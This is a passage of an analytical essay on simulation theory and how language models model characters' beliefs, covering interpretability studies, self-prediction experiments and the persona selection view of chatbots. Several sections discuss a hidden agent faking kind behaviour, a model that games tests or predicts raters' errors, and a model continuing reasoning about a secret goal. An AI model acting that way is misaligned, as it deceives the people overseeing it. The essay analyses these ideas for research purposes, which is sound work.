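Davies tried to prevent the collapse by considering what the simulator's thoughts are about. In the example he and Stone used, Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B", say, that her keys are in the car or the kitchen and that they aren't in the kitchen. Vincent takes on these thoughts, concludes that the keys are in the car, and attributes this conclusion to Yvonne. While he reasons, he is thinking about keys. He follows a rule of logic, which is different from knowing, even tacitly, that people follow it, and theory theory requires him to know something about people.

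Robins thinks this defense fails when Vincent has to predict a decision. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo, plans to go if it is sunny, and believes it is sunny. Vincent has to keep track of which of these states are beliefs and which are desires, because someone who only wishes it were sunny may stay at home. Robins concludes that Vincent's simulation must contain information about mental states and so must use a psychological theory.

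But Vincent has the same task when he plans his own day, and he doesn't have to label each state as a belief or a desire. His beliefs and desires affect his decisions in different ways. If his pretend beliefs and desires do too, he doesn't need to label them either. This answer requires that people can take on pretend desires, which Nichols and Stich doubted in the case of play. If Vincent can only note that Yvonne wants to see the zoo, he is thinking about her mind, and he needs some principle about what people do when they want things. Ian Ravenscroft raised a similar concern in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003). He found little risk of collapse when people simulate reasoning about facts, but a very great risk when they simulate decisions, if decisions require desires as well as beliefs.

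Heal had a different objection to Davies's defense. Vincent begins with a thought about what Yvonne believes and ends with another. Whatever he thinks about in between, his conclusions about her depend on his premises about her in the pattern that a psychological theory would produce, which is all the account of tacit knowledge requires. Heal suggested that philosophers instead ask whether anyone could think about another person's thoughts about babies without using their own ability to think about babies, which she thinks is impossible.

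Stich and Nichols had proposed a simpler way to distinguish the two theories. On their proposal, simulation theory is right if people predict others with the same body of information that produces their own decisions, even if that information amounts to a theory. Theory theory is right only if the information is stored somewhere else. Heal doubted that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on where it is stored. The location does matter to psychologists, though, and experiments like the one with biased gambles can provide evidence about it.

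The collapse argument doesn't undermine the contrast between reuse and a detached model, or the contrast between working through someone's reasoning and reaching its conclusion by a shortcut. It does undermine the idea that simulators rely on a process and theorists rely on knowledge instead, because applying a theory is also a process. If the theory is detailed enough, the person applying it may go through much the same steps as the person she is thinking about.

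### Storms and sums

John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could not understand anything merely by running a program. He compared a simulation of understanding to a simulation of a rainstorm, which leaves no one wet. Simulating addition is different, because a computer that simulates someone adding 17 and 25 produces the actual sum, 42.

A computer simulating a storm doesn't contain one, because a storm consists of moving air and water. But anything that gets from some numbers to their total is adding, whether it uses neurons, beads or transistors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a cognitive process from the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, a brain and a computer can both work out the grammar of a sentence, although they are made of different things.

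Zack Davis (2024) applied this contrast to language models in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about training AI systems to behave well, and Doomimir, who expects them to kill everyone. Doomimir compares a language model to an alien actress and argues that predicting what drunk people in a bar will say doesn't make the predictor drunk. Simplicia asks why the same argument wouldn't show that a network can predict the answers to modular sums without doing modular arithmetic.

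Modular arithmetic is the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers have trained small neural networks on some of the sums of this kind and found that they also get the remaining ones right, which a memorized list of answers could not do. The researchers could also work out how the networks did it. One kind of network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds their angles by trigonometry, using identities such as:

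cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A slightly different kind of network also uses a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoints of 8 and 10 and of 7 and 11 lie in the direction of 9. All four pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all four midpoints are on the line from 3 to 9, so the line that the midpoint is on determines the sum. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is in the center, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by learning a second circle on which those numbers are close together.

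Both networks learned only to predict answers, and both ended up adding. Doomimir accepts this but thinks that drunkenness is different. To predict what drunks will say, you need to know what they know as well as what you know, and being drunk would only get in the way. With modular arithmetic, he says, a predictor that has the knowledge isn't missing anything else. Acting drunk also takes a clear head. According to Backstage's *How to Act Drunk for a Role*, playing a realistic drunk takes constant vigilance. In *The Norman Conquests*, for instance, the actor playing Norman lies crumpled on the lawn and a moment later has to bounce up showing hardly any sign of drink.

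This is a good answer for drunkenness, since being drunk requires alcohol. But the networks complicate the case of arithmetic too, because neither counts forward from one number by the other, as a child might. They do what the child does only if that means getting the sum, regardless of method.

Predicting a person can even require abilities that the person never used. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A reader who sees 8,633 and has to predict what comes next must find its factors, and for large primes that is vastly harder than multiplying.

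### Planning, wanting and caring

Someone who simulates another person's planning or deduction also plans or deduces, just as simulating a sum involves doing it. A detective who works out how a thief could get into a museum now has a plan that would work as well for her as for him. Similarly, some AI programs work out what another agent will conclude by applying their own inference to its beliefs, as Vincent did with Yvonne's. These programs draw the inferences that they attribute to the other agent. AI researchers call this simulative reasoning, and Barnden's *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as closely related to simulation theory. But a predictor that uses a shortcut doesn't plan or deduce. For example, a detective who knows that this thief always comes in through the skylight can predict his route without planning.

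It is harder to say whether modeling a desire means having it. The detective knows that the thief wants a painting and has worked out what he would do to get it, but she doesn't want it herself. To want something is at least partly to be in a state that moves you to get it, and her model of his desire doesn't move her to get the painting.

A modeled desire by itself causes no action, just as a simulated thermostat heats no house. If the thermostat program is connected to a real thermometer and boiler, it becomes a thermostat, whereas no such connection would turn a weather model into a storm. Similarly, if a machine did whatever its model of an art thief would do, it would go after the painting, find another way in when the skylight was locked, and give up only when a thief would. It would have the part of wanting that leads a thief to steal, though some philosophers would still deny that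 it wanted anything, perhaps because it felt nothing.

The same holds for much of caring. A machine that acted on a model of a devoted nurse would look after patients for as long as the model stayed in control. If the machine only used the model to predict what nurses do, it could understand devotion perfectly and still let the patients die. Caring also usually involves feelings, such as worry, and philosophers disagree about whether simulating a feeling produces a real one. Searle thinks feelings depend on the brain's biology. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organized, so a computer with the right organization would have them. Research on mindreading has not settled this, because it mostly studies creatures that have both the biology and the organization.

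### An agent made of a table

Observers can't always tell from an agent's behavior whether it is planning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. Block thought such a machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed would belong to its programmers.

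An agent could choose its actions from a table that lists every situation it might face and what to do in each. Its choices might exactly match a skilled planner's, so matching behavior doesn't show that two agents go through the same process.

No one could build Block's machine, however. Suppose a table describes each situation by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the shop is open. It would need 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. With 40 features, it would need more than a trillion. The ten million choices in Centaur's training data would fill less than one percent of the 30-feature table, even if no two choices fell in the same row. A table of conversations would be far larger. If there were only ten sensible things to type at each turn, 100 turns would allow 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

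A predictor of limited size that does well in situations it has never met must therefore have something more compact than a lookup table. This is a reason to doubt that language models merely look up their answers, a possibility *Against LLM Reductionism* discusses alongside the idea that they are only "pattern matchers" or "stochastic parrots". But something compact need not be a plan. The shortcut "people go to where they last saw something" covers countless situations in one line. Working through an agent's reasoning is most useful for prediction when a small change in the situation can alter what the agent does, as the roadblock did in the inverse planning example.

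### Three claims about a predictor

The claim that modeling an agent means running one could mean that the predictor carries out the agent's reasoning, that this reasoning controls what the predictor itself does, or that the predictor has goals of its own, regardless of which agents it models.

The detective example shows that a predictor can carry out a thief's reasoning without acting on it. When Centaur plays a game by itself, the modeled choice controls what Centaur does, but Centaur needn't have any further goal, such as winning money or pleasing the researchers. A shopkeeper can have goals of his own while predicting his customers entirely by rules of thumb, without carrying out anyone else's reasoning. There are therefore three separate claims: that a system carries out an agent's reasoning, that the modeled choice controls what the system does, and that the system has goals of its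 own. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

### What the actress argument shows

Doomimir's comparison with an actress is an argument about hidden goals. It can't show that a language model doesn't really do anything its characters do, though people sometimes take it that way. Suppose an actress plays a chess champion in an unscripted scene, against a strong opponent who is trying to win. She can fake the champion's accent and confidence, but she has to find good moves. She can act drunk while sober because people can work out what a drunk would say without drinking, but nobody can reliably produce a champion's moves without some process that finds them.

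The best reply is that this process need not resemble a champion's thinking. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting everyone's text is a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if language models came to think as people do in order to perform it. Critics answer that this may be true of a perfect predictor, but that a limited one might do best by following the steps people take, particularly when people have written them down. Critics also dispute the post's wording. One commenter points out that people can use a predictive model of physics to run simulations, so a system can both predict and simulate. Both sides can accept that something in the model does the reasoning, but they disagree about how human it is.

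The argument is stronger against the claim that a character's reasoning controls what the model does. In Davis's earlier dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Simplicia offers as evidence a conversation in which GPT-4 plays an assistant willing to accept correction. Doomimir dismisses it as roleplay, arguing that GPT-4 could just as easily have claimed to be a cat or a rock if it had been given a different system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model).

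Simplicia's best answer is that the actress doesn't need to be drunk as long as she stays in character. If the model computes what a kind person would do and then does it, people get the kind behavior. She compares this with image generators, which can do a commissioned artist's job even though they don't work like human artists. Doomimir replies that you can't tell from an actress's performance what she will do once she has a reason to stop. A con man who repays a $5 loan may only be hoping that you will lend him more next time.

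Simplicia objects that a hidden difference must show up in behavior under some conditions, and that researchers can look for those conditions. One system had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system often ignored it and kept going right. It had learned something other than what they intended because going right and getting the coin had been the same thing in training, not because it was pretending. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix the problem. Doomimir asks whether Simplicia could have predicted that failure, and says people would have to predict such failures in a sufficiently powerful system.

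Each of them is partly right. The coin shows that training can produce the wrong behavior without any hidden actress, so a failure isn't evidence of one. It also shows that several different processes could produce the same good behavior in training, and Block's table is a more extreme example of this. To find out whether the kind character is in control, researchers need to test the model in conditions where a kind person and some other likely process would act differently. This method would also have trouble if the model contained a con man who knew he was being tested.

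Whether a model of an agent does what the agent does depends on whether the predictor has goals of its own. Comparing the predictor to an actress assumes that it does. An actress had aims before she took any part, such as applause or a salary, and she still has a life outside the play. A language model begins by learning to predict text, and it may have no goals apart from those of the characters it plays. Simplicia makes this point in reply to Doomimir, who says there is no more reason to expect a model of a nice person to take over the whole AI than to expect your beliefs about what your boss wants to take over your brain. She answers that "the model is the model," and that language models aren't agents that have models.

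Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict people's preferences might try to make those preferences easier to predict. This assumes that the system wants to predict well. Quintin Pope answers in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that predicting is something such systems do rather than something they want, just as people see all day but few organize their lives around seeing well. Other critics add that training favors the simplest way to produce good predictions, and that scheming to influence the distant future is a roundabout way to choose the next word.

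Doomimir replies that any system capable of powerful work will need a general search method that it can direct at different targets, and that something inside the system will then have to set the target. Human raters also make mistakes judging a model's answers, so a model that learns to predict what they will reward can score higher than one that does what they hoped for. Training would therefore favor the model that predicts the raters.

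Simplicia doubts that such mistakes would matter much. Researchers have trained networks to recognize handwritten digits with twenty random labels for every correct one, and the networks still performed well, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. But this condition favors Doomimir. Random mistakes cancel out, but if raters consistently prefer a flattering answer to a true one, the wrong label is the most common, and the digit experiment gives no reason to think a network would recover the right one.

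Doomimir's argument is also stronger for today's models than for ones that only predict text. Developers now train models on long tasks and reward them for succeeding, which could favor systems that pursue ends across many steps. But those ends might belong to the character that does the tasks, with no actress behind it. Views of the Assistant, the character a chatbot's developer trains it to present, range from the view that a hidden agent with its own aims is behind it to the view that there is only the character. The actress argument doesn't help to choose between them. It shows that a hidden agent could produce the same performance, which is a reason to look for better evidence. About a year and a half after Davis published the dialogue, one reader wrote in a review that the actress still didn't need to be drunk to act drunk, and that this still didn't tell anyone whether Anthropic's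 model Opus 4.5 was being nice or acting nice.

### Models detailed enough to be persons

Keeping a model from controlling the predictor's actions makes it safer for everyone outside the model. A thief who exists only in a detective's imagination can't steal anything. But a simulated sum is still a sum, unlike a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet. If suffering is more like a sum in this respect, a sufficiently detailed model of someone in pain might suffer whether or not anything acted on its output.

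The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this worry "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A very powerful AI system might study human psychology by simulating large numbers of human minds in enough detail for them to be conscious, putting them through various situations, and deleting them when it no longer needed them. In Bostrom's view, this might be terrible on an enormous scale even though nobody outside the computer would be harmed.

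Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2008. People who build a machine to predict human beings may not intend to create a person, but the machine will search for the model that predicts best, and an extremely accurate model of a person might be a person. The builders would then have created one before deciding whether they should.

Most prediction of people doesn't require a model that does what the person does. The planning model at the junction contained nobody who could be hurt. A mindreader who simulates Sally takes on a couple of her beliefs for a few seconds. The worry applies to models that reproduce far more of someone's mental life, perhaps to predict how she would grieve for her husband or what she would say after years of solitude. Even then, a predictor might get the answer from what other people in such situations have said and done, without reproducing anything like her thoughts.

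Nobody knows how much detail would be too much, since that depends on what makes a mind conscious. Yudkowsky suggested that programmers would not need a full answer if they had a test that never passed a model that was a person, even if it wrongly rejected any number of harmless models. A machine could then use only the models that passed. He did not claim to have a test that would do this for useful models of people.

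## How language models track what characters believe

Language models learn to predict text, which is often hard to do without keeping track of who knows what. Suppose a countess leaves a letter in her desk, and while she is out her butler hides it in the piano. Some pages later she comes home, determined to burn the letter, and hurries to the... The next word is probably "desk", or "piano" if the maid has told her what the butler did. A model that tracked only where the letter is, or only where she left it, would get one of these versions wrong. Training therefore favors whatever distinguishes a character's beliefs from the facts, whether that is a detailed model of the character or a shortcut that usually works.

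This ability develops during ordinary training on text. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates how other models work. The system found components that the paper calls belief heads in Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text. As Pythia-1B got better at answering questions about beliefs during training, disabling these components damaged its answers more.

### What test scores show

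Early results on mindreading tests were contradictory. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tests, about as many as six-year-old children. But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such tests could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognize that she would now know what was in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe later work by Pi and colleagues, who traced many of these failures to a poor grasp of transparent bags rather than of beliefs. When Pi and colleagues spelled out what transparency implies, many of the errors disappeared.

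Newer models do much better, even on tests where they must act on what they infer. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to bring about particular beliefs in others. On the tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 just under half the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a third, while the small Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. In *OmniToM* (2026), which has models set out the beliefs in a story, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91 at classifying the content of beliefs in false-belief stories.

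*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories. In one, an employee decides each day whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Several models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tried to anticipate what they expected of it. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people, and three older models earned much less. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average by adjusting to how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning.

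The older models earned more when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and it predicted the employer better than chance. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's model went from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped these two models mainly by making them less repetitive.

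It is therefore risky to infer from a good score that a model has worked out what someone else is thinking. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement about models comes from confusing two questions: whether a model gives the answers that people give, and whether it reaches them in the same way. They compare mindreading tests to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but this would not show that people pass in the same way. Hu and colleagues add that psychologists haven't settled how people read minds either. Researchers have to examine a model's internal processing to find out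 how it reaches its answers.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories about what characters see and believe. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed the story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. They then trained simple classifiers on this activity. The classifiers could predict whether the statement was true from the activity of many heads. They could predict whether Noor believed it, with more than 80 percent accuracy, from a smaller group of heads in the middle layers.

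The researchers also changed the activity, pushing it toward the pattern for a false statement that the character believes. This raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33 to 66 percent but lowered its accuracy on stories in which the character was right from 95 to 85 percent. Pushing in random directions made almost no difference. Mistral evidently uses some of this information when it answers. The result was weaker in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of scenarios it got right in both versions hardly changed, from 37 to 38 percent. The push may have done little more to DeepSeek-7B than make one kind of answer more common.

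### How a model looks up a belief

These experiments showed that a model contains information about beliefs, but not how it gets from a story to an answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked this out for very simple stories. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

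A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Attention lets a word's numbers draw on those of earlier words. As Llama-3-70B processes the story, it marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which is now in effect labeled "second character, second object, second drink".

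When the question mentions Carla and the cup again, the model copies their marks to the last position in the text, where it will produce its answer. These copies match the ones on the label at "coffee", and attention uses the match to fetch the rest of the label, "second drink". The model then searches again for the drink with that mark and fetches the word "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. They suggest that models learn to work this way because a model can't predict which details it will need later while it is processing a story, so it is more practical to label them for retrieval.

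To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the numbers at the last position from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the position contained the drink itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so this result is hard to explain unless the position contained something like "first drink" at that stage.

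Swapping the model's activations at the words for the drinks also made it name the wrong drink, but only between layers 33 and 38. This fits the idea that these words carry labels for the character and object they belong to.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla is doing, the model has to infer that he knows about the coffee. It does this with a third lookback, to the sentence about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues copied the model's activity for this sentence from a story where one character could see the other into a story where he couldn't, and its answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They are less sure what information this lookback retrieves. They studied only cases the model got right, with two characters and two objects, but found similar mechanisms in a larger Llama model and in a smaller one from another family.

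### Belief and fact

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked how a model avoids confusing what a character believes with what is true. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The part of the model's activity that determined which color it named worked almost the same way for the belief and the fact, rather than each being stored in a separate place. The researchers developed an intervention to change answers about Anna's belief, and it was 87 to 95 percent as effective at changing answers about the real cup.

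The difference arises when the model reaches the question. A separate part of its activity at that point acts as a switch that selects either the believed color or the real one. The researchers copied this activity from a text about someone's belief involving a different object and color, and inserted it as the model processed a question it would otherwise have answered with the cup's real color. Every time, the model answered with the color Anna believed the cup to be, not the color from the other text. When they removed the switch for beliefs from one model, OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 percent to zero.

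In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers found that models handle beliefs, portraits, films, the past and hypothetical situations in much the same way. An intervention that controlled which color a model gave for one of these also worked on the others. Zaitchik's photograph test was meant to separate difficulty with minds from difficulty with anything that can be out of date. The models in this experiment seem not to make that distinction, and to process a belief like any other representation that may differ from the facts.

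### Reuse, step-by-step model or shortcut

The mechanism Prakash and colleagues found looks like a detached model. It records who did what to which object and retrieves that record when it is needed to answer the question. This doesn't require Llama to make a decision of its own or to imagine being Carla.

The shared storage that Steele and colleagues found is better evidence of a general storage mechanism than of simulation. A simulationist could argue that if a model's record of the real cup counts as its own belief, then the model uses one mechanism for its own beliefs and Anna's, which sounds like reuse. But the model also uses that mechanism for paintings, and it presumably doesn't find the color of a painted flower by simulating the painting.

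It is harder to say whether the mechanism works out beliefs step by step or takes a shortcut. When neither character can see the other, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", so a model could answer correctly without representing her belief. The stories about who can see whom are better evidence of an intermediate step. In one of Steele and colleagues' experiments, two people painted a cup different colors and Carol saw only one of them do it. Changing which painter she saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99 percent of cases, as it should if the model works from what she saw to what she believes. Steele and colleagues also describe *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), in which Sean Trott and colleagues tested 41 models. Larger models were more sensitive to what characters could know, but the statistics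 of language did not fully explain the same sensitivity in people.

So far, the evidence favors a short step-by-step model of how people come to have beliefs. That evidence doesn't cover decisions, since none of these mechanisms involves what a character wants. Predicting actions was once a separate difficulty for language models. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues collected, GPT-4 was right about 98 percent of false beliefs but only 81 percent of the resulting actions. For Claude 2, the figures were 75 and 36 percent. Present models do far better on such tests, but researchers have not traced how they get from a character's beliefs and aims to her choice, which is where simulationists would expect to find reuse.

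### Filtering the story

Some researchers have used simulation theory to design better prompts. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) had models answer in two stages. The model first cut the story down to what the character knew, then answered a question about her using only the shortened version. For Sally, this means deleting the part where Anne moves the marble, so the model can answer by saying where the marble is in the shortened story. The models did substantially better with this method, which needed no extra training.

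This quarantine is effective because the misleading fact is no longer there to interfere. It is weaker evidence that models simulate anyone. The second stage resembles simulation, since the model answers a question about Sally with its ordinary ability to answer questions about a story. But the hard part of the task is deciding what Sally knows, which the model has to do in the first stage, by whatever means it has. The improvement mainly shows that the models of 2023 had trouble ignoring facts that Sally didn't know.

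### Whether models can predict themselves

A system that predicts others by reusing its own decision-making should be especially good at predicting itself, because the process it reuses is the one that produces its behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on more than the record. When the researchers altered a model's behavior, its predictions changed to match. One of the researchers mentioned "self-simulation" as a possible mechanism in a LessWrong discussion, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, but said that they did not know what was going on inside the models.

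Other researchers have suggested that models have an advantage in predicting themselves only because they are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that controlled for this resemblance and found no further advantage in self-prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that Binder and colleagues saw strong signs of the effect only after they had specially trained their models.

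The newest experiments mostly count against self-simulation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict nine kinds of their own behavior, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when the user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact questions used to measure their behavior. But it was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better still (0.35).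 On some of the tests, most of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so these results can't be explained by all models behaving alike.

One clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted less harmful behavior than they did for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models rely on a theory of how AI assistants behave, with a bias in their own favor, which is roughly what a theory theorist would say about people.

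By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. A model's written reasoning may help it explain its answer, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before answering. Similarity could still account for some of the advantage, since the other explanations came from less closely related models.

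These experiments provide little reason to think that models usually predict themselves by running their own decision-making. They are also an indirect test of reuse, because a model could simulate itself when asked about itself and still use a detached model for everyone else. A system that does reuse its own decision-making may also predict itself badly if the process doesn't run properly on imagined inputs, which is one explanation of why mug owners misjudged the price they would ask.

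### Egocentric errors in models

Simulationists count people's egocentric errors as evidence of reuse. Small language models seem to make the same errors. Mistral-7B got only a third of false beliefs right, and it usually answered as if the character knew the facts the narrator had supplied. Its accuracy rose to 49 percent when Zhu and colleagues just weakened the signal for what was true. Steele and colleagues found that models also tend to give a cup's real color when a question doesn't specify whose view is meant.

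This need not be the kind of leak simulationists have in mind. Most sentences about where something is give its real location, so treating the facts as the default usually helps a system predict text. The system would make mistakes about Sally whenever that default was stronger than its ability to track her beliefs, even if it never simulated her.

Larger models seem to have stopped making the error, at least in simple stories. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave OpenAI's models Birch and Bloom's story about the violin, in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o-mini gave the character only a 12 to 35 percent chance of looking in the blue container, where she had left the violin, because it was mostly answering where the violin might be. GPT-4o did better when it was told where the violin was than when it wasn't,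 the reverse of the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 put the chance at about 100 percent whatever it was told about the violin's location. Adults in the original experiment were much less certain, so GPT-5 reasons about the character more consistently than they do but imitates them poorly.

Yongsatianchot then asked the models to predict how average people would answer, which tests whether a capable model can set its own ability aside when it represents someone less able. GPT-5 overestimated how well people reason. It predicted that they would give the blue container 80 to 85 percent, but they gave it between 59 and 71. Its prediction fell between its own answer and theirs, as it would if GPT-5 had started from its own view and adjusted too little, which Epley thinks people do.

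GPT-5's written reasoning suggests another explanation. In about half of the cases, it mentioned research in which 80 to 90 percent of people choose the original container. Those studies mostly used two containers rather than four, so GPT-5 may have recalled a real finding and applied it to the wrong experiment. That would be a mistake in its theory of people rather than a failure of quarantine. A better test would use a task for which the model couldn't recall published results. Models can learn to reproduce human limits from suitable data, as Centaur did in a simple game.

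## Whether a language model acts through its models of characters

Simulationists think that people reuse their own decision-making to predict others. A language model would have to work the other way round, since it learns to predict what people and characters will say before it has any behavior of its own. Developers then make it a chatbot by training it to write the replies of one character, the Assistant. The model may produce those replies with the same machinery it uses to predict what a jealous colleague in a novel would say. People can predict an action without taking it, but when a chatbot predicts what the Assistant would do, it also does it.

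### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, names this idea and collects the evidence for it, but credits the idea itself to earlier writers. It divides a chatbot's training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text of every kind, and so learns to play the people and characters in it, which are called its personas.

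In post-training, developers encourage some of the Assistant's replies and discourage others. According to the persona selection model, each reply is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A model that learns to give patient, accurate answers should also start to resemble patient, accurate people in other ways. On this view, developers choose and refine a character that the model could already play, rather than building an agent from nothing.

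Some of the Assistant's odder remarks fit this picture. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Developers had no reason to train for any of this. But a language model could produce these remarks without modeling a character. For example, people explaining a craving for sugar usually do write "our ancestors", and the model could have learned the phrase as a shortcut.

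Marks and colleagues describe a result by Lukas Berglund and colleagues that is harder to attribute to copied phrases. Berglund's team trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, so what it had learned about the character had changed how it behaved when playing that character.

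### The Assistant among other characters

If the Assistant is one persona among many, a model's internal activity when it plays the Assistant should be related to its activity when it plays other personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer questions in 275 roles, including consultant, pirate, ghost and swarm, and recorded their average activity in each. They subtracted the average across all roles from the activity of the ordinary Assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The consultant and reviewer roles lie toward the Assistant's end, and the ghost and bard roles toward the other.

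Researchers can steer a model by adding such a direction to its activity as it writes, or by subtracting it. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally wrote that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu's team steered it away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had been pre-trained but not post-trained, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore had a related meaning before anyone trained the model to be an assistant. But the researchers had found the direction in the chat models, so they did not show that the base models already contained the Assistant. They think post-training started from helpful human types and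 added other associations, such as being an AI.

Conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed a model about its own nature, moved its activity away from the Assistant's end of the axis, and models that had moved away were more likely to answer harmful requests. Limiting how far the activity could move reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to provoke them, without making the models less capable.

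### Emotions that belong to whoever is speaking

Post-training could have given the Assistant its own version of fear or affection, separate from whatever the model uses for people in stories. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and found the pattern of activity that went with each emotion. They then used these patterns from fictional characters to steer the Assistant.

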